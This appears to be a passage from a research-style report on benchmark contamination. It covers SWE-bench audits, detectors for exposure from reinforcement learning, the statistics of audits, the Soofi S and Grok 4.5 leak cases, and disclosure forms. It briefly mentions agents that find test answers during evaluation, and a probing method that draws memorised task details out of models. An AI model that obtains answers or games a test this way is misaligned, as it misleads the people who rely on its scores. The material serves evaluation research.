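A software task may require a long program, but remembering a single name from earlier exposure can decide whether a model passes. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a problem description and the project's code from before the fix. Its changes have to pass hidden tests for the new behavior and older tests that check that nothing else has broken. The hidden tests can require a name that the description omits, such as the "edit_only" parameter described earlier.

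In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to draw task details out of GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It could vary the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt to earlier responses.

A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each response contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the information, and people then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

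| Model | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task identifier | Details of the description and the fix, including a new rule for usernames and exact line numbers |
| GPT-5.2 | The identifier and part of the description | The condition that the fix added, with the correct file and function |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The identifier and the subject of the fix | The file and function, a comment word for word and the four lines of code below it |

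The Gemini example is the strongest because the prompt revealed so little. Part of GPT-5.2's answer follows from the description, which says the login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Claude's example is clear evidence of exposure to the project, but the fix deleted the lines that Claude quoted, so a model could have learned them from the older code without seeing the fix.

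OpenAI concludes that all three models had trained on some of the problems and solutions, but it doesn't report how many tasks gave strong evidence of this, so the fraction of tasks they had trained on is unknown. Such exposure is hard to avoid when training on public code, because the current version of a project contains the fixes.

#### Faulty tasks

Contamination was only part of the reason for abandoning the benchmark. OpenAI also had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

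| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check behavior that the description omits | 18.8% | The original change fixed three faults, but the description covers only one |
| Other serious faults | 5.1% | |

Together these make up about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If a clean model could solve none of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

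The faults also make contamination more harmful, because exposure can supply details that a clean model has to guess. The faults and the contamination led OpenAI to stop reporting the scores. The audit doesn't estimate how many points exposure added.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probing method had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI later audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Reviewers using AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers counted 249.

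The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks by then, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Exposure or good guesses could explain this. Some of the tests also accepted incomplete fixes. An auditor of a coding benchmark therefore has to check the tests before attributing an unexpected success to contamination.

### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards those that end in the correct answer. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why many probability-based tests miss contamination from this kind of training. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning make the text in the training data more probable, whereas reinforcement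 learning does this for the model's own successful solutions, which may look nothing like the benchmark's reference solution.

In a common version, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution receives an advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, all the rewards are equal and the model learns almost nothing from the problem.

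Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, compared the two kinds of training directly. They selected MATH problems that Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, solved only some of the time, then trained the model on 64 of them and held out another 64. In the reinforcement learning runs, the 64 training problems made up a tenth of the training set. The table shows how well two gray-box scores separated the training problems from the held-out ones.

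| Training | AUROC of the loss | AUROC of Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Supervised, two passes | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, same exposure as one pass | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning, same exposure as two passes | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning changed the token probabilities. The loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56, but it rose almost equally for seen and unseen problems, so the increase couldn't be used to identify which ones the model had trained on.

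Accuracy, by contrast, rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the seen problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the unseen ones, which widened the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 points. Because there were so few problems, the 95% interval for the final gap is wide, from 0.8 to 15.9 points. The result suggests that exposure can distort a score without showing up in the loss, but it needs a larger test.

More generally, post-training can weaken the traces that older detectors rely on.

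#### Detectors designed for reinforcement learning

Newer detectors look for a narrowing in the model's reasoning. Tao and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty at each token by its entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain and about 0.69 if it is divided equally between two tokens. Their method, Self-Critique, has three steps:

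1. Ask the model to solve the problem, with the randomness turned off.
2. Show the model its solution and ask for a different one.
3. Compare the two sequences of entropies. A high similarity suggests that the model can't leave the path it learned in training.

The comparison multiplies a cosine similarity by the length of the shorter solution divided by that of the longer one. Tao and colleagues call the method black-box, but it needs token probabilities, so it is gray-box in the terms used here. The probabilities of the three most likely tokens at each step were nearly enough, so the method could work with an API that returns only the top few.

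The experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models that had trained on half the problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two sets of logic puzzles. The detection method's average AUROC was 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other, while loss and Min-K% were close to chance. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the AUROC for each one has a standard error of about 0.09.

Other teams have had less success with Self-Critique. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.51 on eight models. Four of these models came from the same kinds of logic-puzzle experiments as in the original tests, but their AUROC was 0.43 to 0.54, compared with 0.63 to 0.67 originally.

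Zhang and colleagues propose Min-kNN Distance, which needs only the text a model generates. It samples 32 solutions to a problem and matches each with the most similar other solution. The distance between the two is the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The score is the average of the ten smallest distances, and a low score suggests exposure. The older detector CDD compares all the samples with one standard answer. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually leaves two to four distinct ways of solving a problem, so many solutions may be far from that answer but close to each other.

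Min-kNN Distance had an average AUROC of 0.70. For the four publicly released models, the seen problems came from training sets and the unseen ones from other benchmarks. Ordinary perplexity scored higher on these models (0.61 to 0.72) than in the more controlled experiments (0.44 to 0.59), so some of the apparent success may reflect differences between the collections. In another model, trained on both mathematics and code, the AUROC was 0.80 for mathematics and 0.69 for code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that code is harder to detect because programs can solve the same task in more ways.

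An auditor who has access to the model from before reinforcement learning can make a better comparison. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the success rate and token probabilities changed on each problem, then combines these measurements using a classifier trained on problems with a known history. The classifier distinguished seen from unseen problems in the same MATH test split with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.84. The models had trained for up to 60 passes, which probably made detection easier.

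The results depended strongly on whether the model had learned anything from the problem.

| Problems | AUROC over four models |
|---|---|
| Solved every time before and after training | 0.49–0.55 |
| Never solved before or after training | 0.53–0.69 |
| All others | 0.77–0.94 |

This fits the advantage formula, because the model learns almost nothing from a problem it always solves. The missed cases are therefore often those where exposure did not change the score. The method can also give false alarms on easy, unseen problems, because a model's general progress can look like the effect of exposure.

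White-box access has not yet provided a clear advantage. *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's activations after removing key information from a problem or rewording it. Its AUROC was 0.80, 0.63 and 0.54 on three models, while Self-Critique scored 0.70 on one of them and below 0.45 on the others. Each test had only 30 seen and 30 unseen problems, and all the unseen ones came from AIME 2026, so LaRA may partly have detected a difference in style.

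### Summarization, translation and image-based tasks

A high summarization score is very weak evidence of a leak, because in experiments by Palavalli and colleagues, training on the test data usually helped about as much as ordinary training on the task. Training on the reference summaries without the documents gave worse results than no extra pretraining. Training on machine-written summaries of the test documents usually helped, but not on XSum, where those summaries differed most from the reference summaries.

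In translation, Kocyigit and colleagues measured large gains only when the model had trained on both the original sentences and their translations. Corpus searches should therefore look for the two together. A search that counts either one alone as a match will flag many leaks that have little effect on the score.

Liu and colleagues obtained an AUROC of about 0.7 with their before-and-after comparison on image-based mathematics problems, and similar results on instruction-following and tool-use tasks. These tests measure detectability and don't show how much exposure distorts a benchmark score.

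### Why some gains survive rewording

The collapse on reworded MATH problems seems to conflict with Singh's *LeakScale* and with Opoku and Banahene's fine-tuning experiment on GSM8K. In both, most of the gain remained after paraphrasing.

The models had learned different things in these experiments. The small MATH models had memorized a long string of text that followed another exact string. When the wording changed, they could neither recall the solution nor work it out. In *LeakScale*, a short key that stayed the same in every version was enough to recall one of four choices. The GSM8K models were more capable, and the paraphrases kept the numbers, facts and answers, so the models could have recognized the problem from these details or learned a method that worked for both versions.

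Reinforcement learning may also teach a method rather than a particular wording. When Zhang and colleagues paraphrased 300 training problems, the AUROC of Min-kNN Distance fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. This supports the explanation only weakly, because a difference in style between the seen and unseen problems could also remain after paraphrasing.

Rewording a problem and changing its numbers test different things. A memorized answer can still be correct after rewording but is usually wrong when the numbers change. A model that does as well on reworded problems as on the originals may therefore still have memorized the answers. If it also does well with new numbers, it has probably learned a usable method, although it could have learned that method from the leaked items.

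### Comparison by task type

The effects in the table come from particular experiments and are not typical values for current commercial models. "Usable access" means the kind of access that has given the most useful evidence so far.

| Task type | Effect of exposure | Usable access | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 6 to 16 points from four copies in small models with little training data; much less with more data | Corpus; gray-box for large benchmarks | Weak signals from short items |
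| Open-ended mathematics | Almost none up to 10 copies and near-perfect scores around 100, in models of up to 344 million parameters | Corpus; gray-box with a matched clean model | Confusing lost memory with greater difficulty when problems change |
| Coding and agent tasks | Can decide a task through one remembered name; total effect unknown | Corpus; black-box recall probes | Faulty tests, and recall of a project mistaken for recall of its fix |
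| Reasoning after reinforcement learning | A gap of about 8 points in one small experiment | Gray-box, with the model from before this training | Seen and unseen problems that differ in source or difficulty |
| Summarization | Often no more than from new examples of the same kind | Corpus | Confusing practice on similar texts with exposure |
| Translation | Up to 30 BLEU points when both languages leak | Corpus | Counting one-sided leaks as equally serious |
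| Image-based mathematics | Not measured | Gray-box, with the model from before reinforcement learning | Very few experiments |

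## How should an audit result be reported and used?

An auditor who finds no contamination should also report how large a distortion the audit could have missed. Readers can then compare that distortion with the score gap their decision depends on.

### What a negative result leaves open

Suppose an auditor tests a benchmark of 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, with a detector whose efficacy is 0.5. By the planning formula, the audit has an 80% chance of detecting exposure only if the model saw at least 35% of the items. If exposure adds 30 points to accuracy on the exposed items, exposure to 35% of the benchmark distorts the overall score by 0.35 × 30, or about 10 points. The table repeats the calculation for other exposed fractions.

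| Exposed fraction | Chance that the audit misses it | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 3 points |
| 20% | 59% | 6 points |
| 35% | 21% | 10.5 points |
| 50% | 3% | 15 points |

With only 198 clean controls to estimate how the model scores on unseen items, the audit reaches 80% power when 50% of the benchmark is exposed, which distorts the score by 15 points. This assumes a 30-point gain per exposed item, and an auditor should try several values. If a few early copies added only 3 points per exposed item, exposure of 35% of the benchmark would distort the score by about 1 point.

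Suppose a company is choosing between model A, whose audit was negative, and model B, which it knows to be clean. If A scores 74% and B scores 68%, a distortion of 10.5 points would mean that A's clean score is 63.5%, 4.5 points below B's. The negative audit therefore isn't enough to decide between them. If A scores 85% and B scores 60%, the same distortion would still leave A ahead by 14.5 points, about three standard errors on a benchmark of this size. The company can then choose A despite the weak audit.

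These comparisons assume that A was exposed, but it may not have been. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20% chance that A saw 35% of the items and otherwise saw none. A negative result lowers the chance of exposure to about 5%, and the expected distortion falls from 2.1 points to about 0.5. If A may have seen 10% of the items instead, a negative result lowers the chance of exposure only from 20% to 18%, and the expected distortion hardly changes.

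### How far to trust a positive result

The probability that a flagged model was exposed depends on how common exposure was to begin with. By Bayes' rule,

P(exposed, given a positive result) = p × power / (p × power + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the probability of exposure before the test and f is the false-positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 models were exposed, a test with 80% power and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 80 of them, along with 45 of the 900 clean models. Only 80 of the 125 flagged models, or 64%, would really have been exposed. The table shows how this probability varies when power is 80%.

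| Probability before the test | f = 0.1% | f = 5% | f = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 14% | 4% |
| 10% | 99% | 64% | 31% |
| 50% | over 99% | 94% | 80% |

Low power also makes a positive result weaker evidence of exposure. With 17% power, a 5% false-positive rate and a 10% prior probability of exposure, a positive result raises that probability only to 27%.

The strength of a positive result as evidence depends on the test's actual false-positive rate, which can be much higher than its nominal threshold. In the audit by Zarzecki and colleagues, dataset inference flagged an alignment dataset in all 11 Polish models, although only three had apparently trained on it. A positive result therefore did not change the probability of exposure, which remained 3 in 11. Planted markers avoid this problem because their false-positive rate is known in advance.

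### Soofi S and the rephrased GPQA questions

In July 2026, a German consortium released Soofi S, an open language model for German and English with 31.6 billion parameters. The consortium also published QA-base, one of the model's training datasets. Outsiders who examined the dataset found rephrased GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German, including questions from GPQA Diamond.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026) explains how this happened. The consortium had intended QA-base to contain rephrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks, but GPQA has no practice questions. Its whole test set is labelled "train" by default on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The consortium's software selected data by label, so it included the test set. A wider check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks,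 none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

The developers had tracked the model's scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. In the late phase that included QA-base, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Other scores rose too, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data prepared for this phase.

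Nobody has measured how much of the 11-point rise came from exposure, because that would require a matched model trained without the leaked questions. The closest available comparison is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. Soofi S originally led it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). It led by only 1.1 points on MMLU's science and mathematics questions and trailed by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro.

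This contrast makes a substantial distortion plausible. But the standard error of the 9.6-point difference is about 5 points if the two results are independent, so chance could explain much of the lead. Differences in training data could also have helped one model more on GPQA than on the other tests.

Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from the results, recalculated the average scores of all 16 models, and withdrew a group of results that had included it. The rankings they report elsewhere did not change, so the GPQA leak mattered little for a general comparison. But it invalidated the most relevant score for someone choosing between Soofi S and Nemotron for graduate-level science.

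An auditor with less access would have had a harder task. Soofi S has open weights, so gray-box tests were possible. In Shihab and colleagues' small-model experiment, paraphrased leaks produced an efficacy of 0.70. By the planning formula, an efficacy of only 0.18 would give 80% power if Soofi S saw all 198 questions and the auditor knew how unseen questions score. But the rest of GPQA had also leaked, so there were no obvious clean controls. It would be better to compare the final model with a version saved before it trained on QA-base, and check whether the probabilities of GPQA questions had risen more than those of similar questions that were not in the training data.

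With black-box access, an auditor could have noticed the model's large lead over Nemotron, but this alone would not have proved exposure. Asking the model to complete the original questions would probably not have revealed the exposure, because the model had trained on rephrased versions. Comparing its scores on original and rephrased questions could also have missed it, since the leak may have raised both scores.

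The consortium now checks each dataset's contents against the original publication instead of relying on labels, which addresses the cause of the mistake. It also now searches the final training data for n-grams from its test questions, but this search could easily miss another leak of rephrased questions.

### Grok 4.5 and the Cursor codebase

The second case from July 2026 involves a closed model and an internal benchmark. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's internal test of coding agents. Cursor said the size of the effect was unclear, left the score out of the announcement and removed the snapshot from the data for future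 models.

Epoch AI, a research organization, describes CursorBench as a set of ambiguous tasks from real editing sessions, each involving several files. A snapshot of the code from before the change that a task asks for could help the model by familiarizing it with the project, but not the solution. A later snapshot may contain the finished solution, which would count as exposure in the sense used here. Cursor's disclosure doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

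The disclosure is still useful because readers can calculate how much distortion it would take to change their decisions. Cursor publishes the score on its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard with an asterisk and a warning. The table shows Grok 4.5 and three alternatives, at the settings listed on the leaderboard.

| Model and setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, High | 66.7% | $3.91 |
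| Grok 4.5, High | 66.7% | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Max | 62.3% | $5.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Extra High | 59.2% | $1.44 |

Any positive distortion would put Grok 4.5 behind Opus 5, and a distortion of more than 4.4 points would also put it behind Opus 4.8. The latter could happen if the snapshot added 30 points to accuracy on 15% of the tasks. For a buyer who could spend at most $1.51 per task, the highest-scoring alternative is GPT-5.6 Terra, so the buyer's choice would change only if the distortion exceeded 7.5 points. These comparisons ignore sampling error, and Cursor warns that small differences may not be statistically meaningful.

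An outsider could have established very little without the disclosure. The benchmark and the codebase are internal to Cursor, so an outside auditor would have had no known items to test the model's recall with. The main evidence available was Grok 4.5's weaker performance elsewhere. It led Opus 4.8 by 4.4 points on CursorBench but, according to the newsletter review *Model Drop*, trailed it by 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro.

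This difference of about 9 points could have raised suspicion of contamination, but it could also reflect real skill. Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of developers working with agents, so it may be better at the kind of work CursorBench tests, even on projects it has never seen. Access to the weights or token probabilities would not have settled which explanation was right unless the auditor also had the private tasks and suitable controls.

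Cursor could better estimate the distortion because it has the snapshot, the tasks and the model. It could separate the tasks whose solutions were in the snapshot from the others, then compare Grok 4.5 with other models on both groups. A larger advantage for Grok 4.5 on the first group would suggest that the solutions had helped. The comparison would miss any benefit from general familiarity with the code, since that could raise the score on both groups.

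### A disclosure form that allows "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators publish a short form with each score. The form has four fields.

| Field | What a complete entry gives |
|---|---|
| Strata | The score, number of items and margin of error for each subgroup, such as each subject |
| Elicitation budget | The testing software and its version, the computing budget, the number of attempts and how the final result was chosen |
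| Contamination controls | A separate status for each of the five types in their taxonomy |
| Regeneration | Whether there is a published procedure for generating new test items |

Each type of contamination is marked "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". Angulo and colleagues allow "unknown" because outsiders often can't inspect the training data, and requiring certainty would penalize honest evaluators. An "unknown" entry should also give the reason. The evaluator may be unable to verify the answer, nobody may have checked, or the developer may know but keep the answer confidential. Readers can respond differently to each reason, for example by asking for a check if nobody has done one.

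One worked example, for a benchmark on finding the genes behind rare diseases, lists derivative contamination as "not controlled" because the questions come from published case reports. It lists temporal contamination as "unknown" because outsiders can't verify the models' training cutoffs.

For the July cases, the form would list direct contamination as "not controlled" for Soofi S on GPQA Diamond. For Grok 4.5 on CursorBench, outsiders would have to enter "unknown" for direct contamination, but derivative contamination would be "not controlled" because the source code was in the training data. The form might not have caught the Soofi S mistake before release, because the Soofi S developers believed they had used only practice questions and might have entered "controlled" in good faith.

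In the study of existing documents, the two outside coders agreed only modestly, at no more than 0.35 on any variable. One coder later recoded five documents and matched the earlier codes much better, at 0.84. This suggests carelessness was not the main problem, though five documents from one coder are weak evidence. Many disputes were about whether a category applied at all, including 10 of the 18 remaining disagreements about acquired contamination (when an agent finds the answers during the test).

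Angulo and colleagues have since added rules for such cases but have not tested them. Completing the form may be easier than coding someone else's document, because evaluators know how they ran their own test. They would still have to decide which categories apply, and nobody has studied how reliably they do so.

The same study found that only 5% of the 38 documents fully described their controls for direct contamination, and none covered all five types. The form would make such gaps visible, but it relies on self-reporting, so it can't prevent false entries.

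It also has no dedicated place for an audit's power. A developer who removed exact copies could enter "controlled" even if rephrased questions remained. Evaluators could add this information to the note that accompanies each status. For the 198-item audit described above, the note could read: "The gray-box test found no exposure. It had 80% power if 35% of items were exposed verbatim. Exposure could still have distorted the score by about 10 points if those items gained 30 points each." The note should also state how the auditor checked the false-positive rate.

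### Opening the training data or hiding the test

Publishing training data gives outsiders the most direct way to find a leak. It worked quickly in the Soofi S case, where The Decoder reported the release on July 13 and the correction on July 24. But developers can't always publish all of it. The consortium can't redistribute a commercially licensed newspaper archive that made up 1.3% of the data prepared for the main training phase.

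Open data can also spread contamination to other models. Another developer could have downloaded the original QA-base and trained a model on its rephrased GPQA questions. Droste and colleagues have released a corrected version, but people may still have copies of the original. Developers who reuse public datasets therefore need to check them again when someone reports contamination.

Companies that won't publish their training data could give outside evaluators confidential access. An evaluator could submit test questions to a search tool that runs on the company's computers and returns only the matches. The tool would need to search for similar meanings as well as exact wording, and cover post-training data. Access to versions of the model before and after each training stage would also help. Both kinds of access would probably be more useful for detecting contamination than the final weights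 alone, since white-box detectors have shown little dependable advantage on well-matched texts.

Private test sets are used to prevent exposure rather than detect it. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

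One precedent is the SAT, an American university admissions test. The College Board keeps its active questions secret but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. AI test questions are harder to keep secret because evaluators must send every question to the model, and the company hosting the model can record them.

The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't check the questions or the answer key. Truong and colleagues warn of conflicts of interest when one organization creates the benchmark, runs the evaluations and sells services to the companies it tests. Publishing the design helps outsiders judge what a test is supposed to measure, but it doesn't let them find errors in the answer key or the scoring program. OpenAI found such faults in many SWE-bench Verified tasks by reviewing them individually. An independent auditor could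 review a private benchmark's tasks this way under a confidentiality agreement.

Both July cases illustrate the problem of trust. Ellamind, a company in the Soofi consortium, tested the model on questions it had withheld from training and reported that the results held up. That evidence is useful, but it comes from one of the model's developers. In the other case, Cursor owned the benchmark and helped train the model. It kept the benchmark internal, but the related code still got into the training data.

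The 2026 study of 60 benchmarks described in *EvalSafetyGap* also found that benchmarks with private test sets saturate about as quickly as public ones. This is evidence that secrecy doesn't keep a benchmark useful for longer, although private and public benchmarks may differ in difficulty, which could hide a benefit. Private tests may still prevent contamination, because models can also reach high scores through real improvement. A private test can therefore make scores easier to trust until it saturates, but its developers will still need to replace it as models improve.
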